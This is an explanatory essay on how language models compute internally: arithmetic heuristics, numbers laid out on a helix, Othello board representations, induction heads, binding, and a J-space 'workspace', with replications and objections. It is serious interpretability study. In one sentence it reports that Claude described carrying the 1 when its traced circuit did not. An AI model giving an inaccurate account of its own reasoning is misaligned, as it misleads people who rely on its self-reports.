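### How simple rules single out an answer

To see what these neurons do, the researchers plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. Most plots showed recognisable patterns, which the researchers sorted into types.

| Type of heuristic | Example of what activates the neuron |
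|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several answers (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Ninety-one percent of the top neurons fitted at least one type. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that match their pattern, and the model picks the answer with the highest total.

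As a simplified example, suppose a model is calculating 226 − 68. One neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 179, and another adds a point to every answer ending in 8, so 158, 168 and 178 have two points each. If a third neuron adds a point to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 158 has the most points. With 34 ranges of 30 numbers, ten last digits and three remainders, 47 such rules could single out any answer from 0 to 999. Real models use many more neurons, which overlap and are often wrong.

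Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that type applied to, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell only partway because several types support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to a problem brought accuracy close to zero.

These ablations are better evidence than the labels, because people chose the types and a neuron counted as a match if as few as 60% of its top-activating inputs fit the pattern. The experiments show that the neurons are necessary, but not how much of the accuracy comes from heuristics.

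The model's errors also fit this account. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, it had enough relevant heuristics, but together they gave slightly less support to the right answer, which wouldn't happen with a correct general procedure.

### Adding 36 and 59

A neuron can respond to answers between 150 and 180 before the model has worked out the exact answer, because the approximate size of the two numbers being added is enough to give a rough range. An exact sum is harder to detect, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that a single layer of neurons can't do it.

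Suppose a neuron adds up a contribution from each number and activates if the total is above zero. To detect sums of 5, it has to activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the four contributions together are above zero. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and at least one of those pairs must be above zero, so the neuron also activates for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. A network therefore needs an intermediate step to detect sums of exactly 5.

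The Anthropic researchers found such a step when they traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two paths at once:

- **Approximate size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to an entry like one in a child's addition table, which gives a last digit of 5.

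Later features combine the two. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

Claude gets the tens digit from the approximate size of the sum, rather than by carrying a 1 into the next column as in Book B. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the approximate path was mostly unaffected and the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete. The researchers also traced the features through a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, and this substitute only approximates the original layers.

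The table entry for 6 and 9 was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, including a table of astronomical measurements and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the citation, the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

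This does not fit neatly with either view. The entry handles only one pair of digits, like a rule in the breadth view, but the model reuses it in unrelated subjects, like an operation in the machinery view. Some other part of the model must also detect that a citation calls for addition, and the researchers had not worked out how.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes addition very differently. The study tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, a curve like a coiled spring. Each number has a position along a line, which gives its size, and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

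On such circles, adding a number means rotating by its angle. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. The table gives the positions on all four circles, counted in steps.

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
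|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 (a multiple of 5) |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 (ends in 5) |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last circle could give the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The other circles help to correct such errors.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activation for a number to nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle. They then inserted the result while the model was working on a different sum. This raised the score of the matching answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the full activation of 4,096 coordinates. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

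"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that in GPT-J, attention heads move the helices representing the two numbers to the final position, feed-forward layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. The paper calls this the "Clock" algorithm, after a method other researchers had found in small networks trained only on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

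### Two accounts of the same neurons

The helix and the heuristics mostly describe the same thing at different levels. The helix is how the model lays out numbers, and each heuristic picks out a region of that layout. Both teams studied similar neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to an important neuron rises and falls in waves as the numbers change. If that input peaks at every sum ending in 5, and the neuron activates only when the input is above a certain level, then the neuron responds to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit-pattern heuristic.

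The match isn't perfect. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept only about 75% of the performance. Some heuristics depend on remainders after division by numbers such as 3 or 7, which don't correspond to any of the four circles. The Anthropic researchers also found features for sums that start with particular digits, and waves don't describe these features well.

A real disagreement remains about how the model combines the two numbers. To rotate one number by another, a network could use the identity

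cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

which works the same way for every *a* and *b*. That would be a general operation, at least within arithmetic. It could also use a table of digit pairs, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step, and they accept that the Clock might be one of several methods that a model uses together. Their evidence supports a general *representation* of numbers more strongly than a general procedure for adding them.

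### The same sums in words and code

If arithmetic depends on many narrow rules, a model might learn one set for equations, another for word problems and a third for code. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The format affected accuracy. The largest model got 97% of multiplications right in Python code, 75% in ordinary symbols and 65% in word problems.

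The researchers identified the most important neurons for each format separately and kept those that appeared on all three lists. Switching off these shared neurons badly damaged arithmetic in every format, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. With the earlier layers and attention intact, keeping only the shared neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of the performance.

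They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. It corrected 80–85% of multiplication errors. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

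The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because the successful run used the same two numbers and its later layers already contained the answer, so copying its activations may simply have copied the answer. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly distinguishes transferring the state of a successful run from transferring an operation. The ablations are stronger evidence that the formats share neurons.

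On average, only 30.6% of those neurons fell into exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though the types overlapped considerably for the rest. Still, the model doesn't appear to learn arithmetic from scratch for each kind of text, and Naganna and colleagues argue that most failures come from how the model activates the shared neurons in a given format.

### A board inside a network

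Researchers have used the board game Othello to study whether simple rules add up to a model of a situation, which is hard to test with arithmetic. Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board, and a player traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own and flips them to their own colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the pieces already on the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

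In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it any information about the board, the colours of the discs or flipping. According to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, 0.01% of the trained network's moves were illegal, compared with 93.29% before training.

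Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from another network's activations. The probes could identify what was on each square, but only if they were neural networks with an extra layer. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell says this left her unimpressed, because a powerful probe might itself have computed the board from a compressed list of moves.

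Neel Nanda and colleagues answered that objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to identify whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were right 99.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probes detected a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the network was using the information. Mitchell and her collaborators tried to disprove the result but failed.

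### The rules behind the board

In 2024, trainees working with Nanda examined how the network builds its board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports many separate rules, each limited to a small area. One rule runs roughly as follows:

*If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the opponent.*

The rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

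Other neurons respond to arrangements of pieces that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three layers detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly. As in arithmetic, no single rule contributes much. Removing one of the neurons that promote a move usually had a small effect, lowering the move's probability by 1.5% on average.

All 1,036 arrangements follow from one rule of the game. A move is legal if a straight line from the empty square crosses one or more opposing pieces and ends at one of the player's own. If *d* squares lie beyond the empty square in some direction, the line can cross from 1 to *d* − 1 opposing pieces, which gives *d* − 1 arrangements. Across all squares and directions, this gives 672 arrangements along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. The network has different neurons for different squares, whereas a programmer would write the rule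 once.

A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* objects that the rules the network learned may still be an algorithm. A short program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, which would look like unrelated rules if they all ran at once. The network has to run many at once because it has only eight layers, and replaying a game move by move can take 60 steps.

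The objection is a good argument against the idea that local rules show a lack of order, but it doesn't show that the network contains the short rule. To show that, someone would have to find a part of the network that many squares share, and show that damaging it affects predictions of legal moves all over the board. The trainees did not find such a part, though they say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm.

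### Maps that fail after a detour

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal moves are a weak test of whether a network has learned a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, makes only legal moves until a column fills up. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, more than 99% of its moves are legal.

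They propose two stricter tests, which they applied to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan:

- **Compression.** If two routes lead to the same junction, the model should allow the same onward routes from both.
- **Distinction.** If two routes lead to different junctions, the model should allow the onward routes that are possible from one and not from the other.

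The transformers chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes even suggested that they tracked the taxi's location. But they did poorly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each model's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route-finding broke down when the researchers added detours.

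A driver with a correct map can recover from a wrong turn, so this is strong evidence that the models lacked one. It doesn't show that transformers can't learn a correct map. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly generated games handled detours, while one trained on championship games did not. Random games include many strange positions, most of which strong players avoid. Training only on sensible moves does less to teach a network what happens after a bad one.

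### Is a board made of heuristics a world model?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell argues that the Othello network's representation of the board probably isn't a world model. She says a world model should capture something causal and abstract about the world and be easy to use. She accepts that the representation is causal, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient. She compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. One sign that it falls short, she argues, is that the network couldn't easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

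The network would fail that test even if it had learned the rule perfectly, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A better test would add those tokens, train the network on a few games on the larger board, and compare it with a new network. If the original network had learned a general rule for flipping pieces, it should need far fewer games than the new one.

Others think the evidence for world models is already good. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, calls the Othello work a "compelling demonstration" in *Does AI understand the world*. The findings about local rules don't refute him, because they concern how the network builds its board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict legal moves. A network can build a world model from many separate rules, provided that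 the parts fit together, which the streets in the Manhattan navigation model's map did not.

Heuristics and world models are not entirely separate alternatives, because many narrow rules can together produce a coherent board. Quanta Magazine says that researchers who look for a whole world model find scattered heuristics instead, but it calls such heuristics "hardly worthless". This matters for the breadth view, and supporters of the machinery view need evidence of an operation that does more than combine narrow rules.

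In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy and value network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. They found that the network represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Looking ahead goes beyond recognising a pattern on the current board, although a network could still do it with many rules, each for a particular kind of position.

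### From small networks to frontier models

These experiments show that a model can be highly accurate without using a short general procedure. This holds for larger networks as well as tiny ones, since Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in a model with 70 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product. But both models are well behind the most capable ones available today.

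The arithmetic experiments also measured only what a model can do in one step, before it writes anything. Frontier models can write out a long addition digit by digit or run a program to do it, so their performance on hard mathematics depends on much more than the circuit for 36 + 59. The circuit may also differ between models, because some split numbers into single digits, which makes column-by-column addition easier to learn.

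The Othello network may exaggerate how much models rely on separate rules. It has 25 million parameters, or about 24,000 for each of the 1,036 arrangements, so it has little need to share parts between rules. A language model has far fewer parameters relative to what it must learn and should benefit more from sharing. Nanda's *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* describes a general tension between studying small models that are simple enough to understand and studying real ones that are messy.

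The choice of tasks also matters. Single-digit addition has only 100 cases, so a lookup table works well, whereas nobody could list the cases that a legal argument or a new proof might involve. Even in arithmetic, the rules depend on a more general mechanism. In Llama3-8B, the same three attention heads copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position for all four operations, whichever numbers the problem contained.

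## Operations that work on any content

Copying a number to the place where a sum is computed is a simple operation that works for any number. Researchers have found several other operations inside language models that work regardless of content, and these are the strongest internal evidence for the machinery view.

### Induction heads

The best understood is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C, then some other material, and then A again. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains how heads in two layers work together to predict B:

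1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" copies information from each token to the next one. The vector at B now also contains a record that A came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with the records at all earlier positions and finds the match at B.
3. The head attends to B and copies information about it to the end of the text.
4. The head's output weights turn that information into a higher score for B as the next token.

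As a rule for an inference engine, this would be:

*If the current token is X, and Y followed X earlier in the text, then predict Y.*

X and Y are variables, as in the grandmother rule. The four steps don't depend on a stored link between A and B, so the heads can continue a pair that never occurred in training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and one mechanism can handle them all.

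*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes how researchers test this. They repeat a random sequence of tokens and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Stored knowledge doesn't help predict the first copy, because the tokens are random, but an induction head can predict nearly every token in the second.

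*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence that these heads matter for learning from a prompt. The clearest experiments used models with one to three layers and no feed-forward parts. The researchers measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew when induction heads appeared during training, and it shrank when the researchers removed the heads.

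The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes an experiment on OPT-66B in which other researchers removed up to 70% of the attention heads with little loss of performance. The heads that mattered for learning from examples were much the same from task to task, and some of them behaved like induction heads. The machinery view predicts this kind of reuse. But GPT-2 seems to implement even this simple operation in more than one way, with a second kind of induction head that finds the matching token and then moves one position forward.

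### Keeping track of what belongs together

To answer a question about Alice after reading "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", a model has to bind each name to the right country as well as copy the answer. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with vectors called binding IDs. The model adds one binding ID to its representations of both "Alice" and "France", and a different one to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". When asked about Alice, it finds the country with the matching ID.

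Swapping the two countries' IDs, without changing the names or the countries themselves, made the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand. An ID contains no information about Alice or France, so it works like a variable that links any items that share it.

Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate use of variables in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models short patterns of arbitrary words, such as "dax wug dax, lorp fim lorp, ven tok", where the next word should be "ven". In another version the second word repeats instead of the first. They found three groups of attention heads, which act in sequence:

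1. **Abstraction.** Heads in early layers replace each word with a variable that depends on how it relates to the other words. "Dax" and "lorp" both become A, and "wug" and "fim" become B.
2. **Induction.** Heads in the middle layers work like induction heads, but on variables. After A B A and A B A, they predict that A will follow the final A B.
3. **Retrieval.** Heads in later layers find the word that A stands for in the current example, "ven", and raise its score.

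To test this, Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of individual heads between prompts that had different patterns or different words. Copying outputs from heads in the first two groups changed which *variable* the model predicted, regardless of the word that filled it, while copying them from heads in the third group changed the word itself. Ablating the heads made the models worse at the task.

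This is close to what an inference engine does when it matches a rule and fills in its variables, and the network learned it from text. But the patterns were very short and depended only on which words were the same. The experiments do not show how often models use this mechanism on a tax question or a proof.

### Two facts in one step

Many questions require a model to use the result of one inference in another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. If it answers immediately, it must do both before it writes anything.

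Older models often knew the two facts a question required but failed to combine them. Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, found that GPT-3 models got about 40% of two-step questions wrong among those whose steps they could answer separately. That share was about the same for larger versions of GPT-3.

One reason is that a transformer goes through its layers in a fixed order. Suppose layer 15 stores the fact about spiders' legs, but the model does not identify the spider until layer 20. By then it is too late to use layer 15, whereas MYCIN's engine could apply any rule at any time. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones. The model then often correctly answered questions it had previously got wrong.

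*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports a more serious failure in models trained on invented facts, such as who was married to whom and where each person was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance at saying where someone's spouse was born, unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could also combine the facts if both had appeared in the same document. A fully general operation would combine any two facts that a model can recall, so these models had learned something narrower.

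### Reading the intermediate step

According to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have developed something similar. Their experiments also show how a model passes the result of one step to the next.

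The researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change to a vector in the middle of the network would affect what the model writes, now or later. For layer ℓ, they calculate

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*_final,t′ is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction is how much each number in *h*_final,t′ changes per small change in each number in *h*_ℓ,t. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts.

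An activation can be read by multiplying it by *J*_ℓ and treating the result as if it came from the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Averaging over a large range of unrelated text is important because a direction might favour "eight" in one prompt only because of the question. If a direction favours "spider" on average, it probably represents spiders in a form the model could put into words.

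Each token has its own direction, or J-lens vector. Only about 25 of these vectors are clearly active at once, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the representations that such small sets can form. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and its contents are meaningful from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

With the spider question, "spider" appeared in the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen replacements. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time.

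The model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6" directly. If the animal swaps worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some "8", both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

In another test, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied it. They then split each representation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from altering the J-space part.

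The model can also chain more than two steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens readings at successively later layers.

### One representation for many questions

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing a model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The same swap changed all four answers, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model stored a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, changing one copy would have affected only one kind of answer.

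The full experiment had 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). When the researchers doubled its strength, that rose to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, calls this meaningful evidence of reuse but not of perfect control. Many failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the lens may have missed the representation the model was using.

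The rest of the network also seems to process the J-space differently from other directions. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space contents between positions. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model's next-word prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. But the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%.

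Parts of a network can share a representation without sharing the operations that use it. One part could hold a narrow rule for capitals and another a narrow rule for currencies, with both using the same representation of "France". The shared format would then be the general part, and most of the knowledge would be in the narrow rules.

### What the workspace is needed for

The researchers suppressed the workspace by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to write, so that they would not simply block the answer. The table shows Sonnet 4.5's results with the widest range of layers.

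| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no change | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
| Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 without suppression | Trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
| Accuracy near zero | Two-step factual questions |

The model's performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write a chain of thought than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

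This result partly fills a gap left by Merullo and colleagues, whose edit damaged recall and spared logic. Here the ablation nearly eliminated two-step inference and spared many tasks that need knowledge. But the two experiments used different models and methods, and the ablation also hurt performance on trivia questions, which mostly require recall. Most of the spared tasks ask the model to choose or find an answer, while most of the damaged ones ask it to produce one, so some of the difference may come from how the model has to answer rather than from reasoning.

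A more controlled experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed almost every answer that required the model to name the language or reason from it, but it hardly affected continuations. Both tasks involve producing text and depend on the passage's language.

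They found the same division with line length. A model continuing a text with short lines has to track how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and swapping numbers there did not change where it broke the line. But when asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and the same kind of swap changed its answer to 65.

So models can use information in at least two ways, one flexible and one tied to a particular task. Much of their ordinary skill with language seems to be task-specific. This fits the breadth view's account of how much of the processing is general, but the general part still matters, because two-step inference nearly disappears without it.

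### Replications and objections

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but note that a transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace.

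Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello network, is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He and two colleagues built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B to try to replicate Anthropic's results. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words gave similar results, but tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy, that the model was weaker, or that his team made mistakes.

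He also describes how a model could appear to infer an answer in steps when it is only adding two associations. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and a "capital city" direction from the rest of the question. Their sum might give Paris without the model identifying France first. Anthropic's timing results count against this for Claude, but Nanda thinks it may explain his results for Qwen.

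Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some representations have the special properties Gurnee and colleagues describe, but they are less sure that these representations form one system. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little effect on each other. One widely used mechanism would support the machinery view more than several separate ones that the same lens happens to detect.

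The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He points out that the J-lens is built from what a model tends to output, so it is unsurprising that the model can report the lens's contents. He also cites an early outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5.

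The first objection is strong against claims about consciousness but weaker against the claims about reasoning. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" will produce the number of an ant's legs, or that replacing "Spanish" will leave a Spanish continuation intact. A reader of Hoel's post who works in AI says the result is just a small set of directions that hold intermediate values and that many later parts of the network reuse, which one should expect from any network that chains steps efficiently. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with the brain, but this plainer result is what matters for the machinery view.

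The lens is also approximate. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens's output mixes words the model is about to write with concepts the model is representing, and proposes ways to separate them.

A list of concepts also leaves out how they fit together. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a reasoner needs to represent who did what (binding). Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, looked for this information in Qwen 3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models. A simple classifier read the roles almost perfectly from the full activations, but it did worse on the J-space than on a random part of the activations of the same size. Suppressing the J-space specifically damaged binding in only one of the three models.

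The J-space can therefore be only part of the machinery. In these models at least, much of the information about who did what is outside it, and reasoning about people or objects has to use both the J-space and that outside information.

### Comparison with an expert system

An expert system also had to match conditions, fill in variables and keep intermediate results. MYCIN stored these results where any other rule could use them. Some AI programs of the 1970s went further, with separate specialist routines that communicated through a shared "blackboard". The psychologist Bernard Baars drew on these programs when he proposed global workspace theory, and the idea has since returned to AI through neuroscience.

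| Job | Expert system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a condition | Looks for the same symbol, or a value that passes a fixed test | Measures how similar two vectors are |
| Filling in a variable | Assigns a value to a named variable | Uses binding IDs and copies values with attention |
| Keeping an intermediate result | Records it for any rule to use | Holds it in activations, partly in the J-space |
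| Chaining steps | Repeats as often as necessary | Limited by the number of layers, unless it writes the steps down |

The expert system has better machinery for chaining, and it never substitutes Bob's country for Alice's if the facts are correct. The operations are mostly old, so they give little support to the full machinery view, but they show that training can produce much of what programmers once had to write.

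Unlike MYCIN, a language model learns its operations. The same training produces both the facts and the operations that use them, so the two are in compatible forms from the start. Cyc's team had to make them compatible by hand whenever it added a reasoner. But learning the operations doesn't by itself make them more powerful.

Inexact matching is a bigger change. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, *s*, for how well it matches, and then divides its attention according to

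weight of position *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*) over all positions

Suppose the current word is "doctor", and the head gives an earlier "doctor" a score of 8, "physician" a score of 6 and each of 20 unrelated words a score of 0. "Doctor" then gets 88% of the head's attention and "physician" gets 12%. If "doctor" is missing from the earlier text, "physician" gets 95%, without anyone having to write a rule that the two words mean nearly the same thing.

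MYCIN's certainty factors were graded too, but they did not measure how closely a case resembled the rule. Its engine couldn't apply a rule about one kind of organism to a similar kind unless somebody had written that in. Inexact matching may explain why models can apply what they know to unfamiliar wording. It may also explain why they sometimes mix up similar names, since a near match can be the wrong one.

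The number of rules a system can check may matter even more. Llama3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so it compares its current activations with about 459,000 patterns for every token. MYCIN had about 500 rules. Cyc had tens of millions of assertions, but its general prover could not search them in time. A transformer avoids this search because it checks every neuron for every token, using a fixed number of multiplications. A neuron is usually a much smaller unit than a MYCIN rule, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is still very large.

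On this evidence, models have learned something like an inference engine, which matches more tolerantly but chains less reliably than a handwritten one. Flexible reasoning needs these operations, but models differ most clearly from expert systems in how much knowledge the operations can use. That favours the breadth view as an explanation of why models do better, though less strongly than it would appear from the numbers alone, because knowledge on this scale would be hard to use without inexact matching, which is itself a kind of machinery.

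If models are weak at chaining inferences, a separate system could do it for them. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (May 2026) proposes joining large learned models to principled inference. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine language models with Cyc in a similar way. Such a system would also let researchers replace the inference method while keeping the learned knowledge the same. If this greatly improved performance on problems with many steps, it would show that models already have the knowledge those problems require but lack a dependable way to combine it.

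## Reasoning in writing, and what reinforcement learning adds

Models can already chain inferences without a separate system by writing down each result and reading it back. This helps when the fact needed for the next step is stored in an earlier layer than the one that produces the previous result. Once a model has written "spider", the word enters the network at the first layer, and layer 15 can use it to recall the number of legs.

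Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times. A swap moves the ball only if it involves the cup the ball is under at that moment, which depends on all the earlier swaps. If a model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step is easy. For example, if the ball is under cup 2 and the next swap is between cups 2 and 5, the model writes 5. There are five positions and ten possible swaps, so a table of 50 entries covers every case. In a network with 32 layers, 1,000 written steps amount to 32,000 layers of processing in sequence.

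A model that has to answer immediately has only 32 layers to work with. It can't follow the ball swap by swap, but it could merge swaps in parallel. One layer might combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the cups, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, and the next layer would combine those rearrangements. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so the model would need to have learned the results of 14,400 combinations instead of 50. Longer lists also need more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed.

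### What written steps make possible

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. They used complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
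|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of gates can solve | Can't follow the cups through lists of every length |
| About log *n* | At most L, the problems that need very little memory | Can't always tell whether one-way roads connect two towns |
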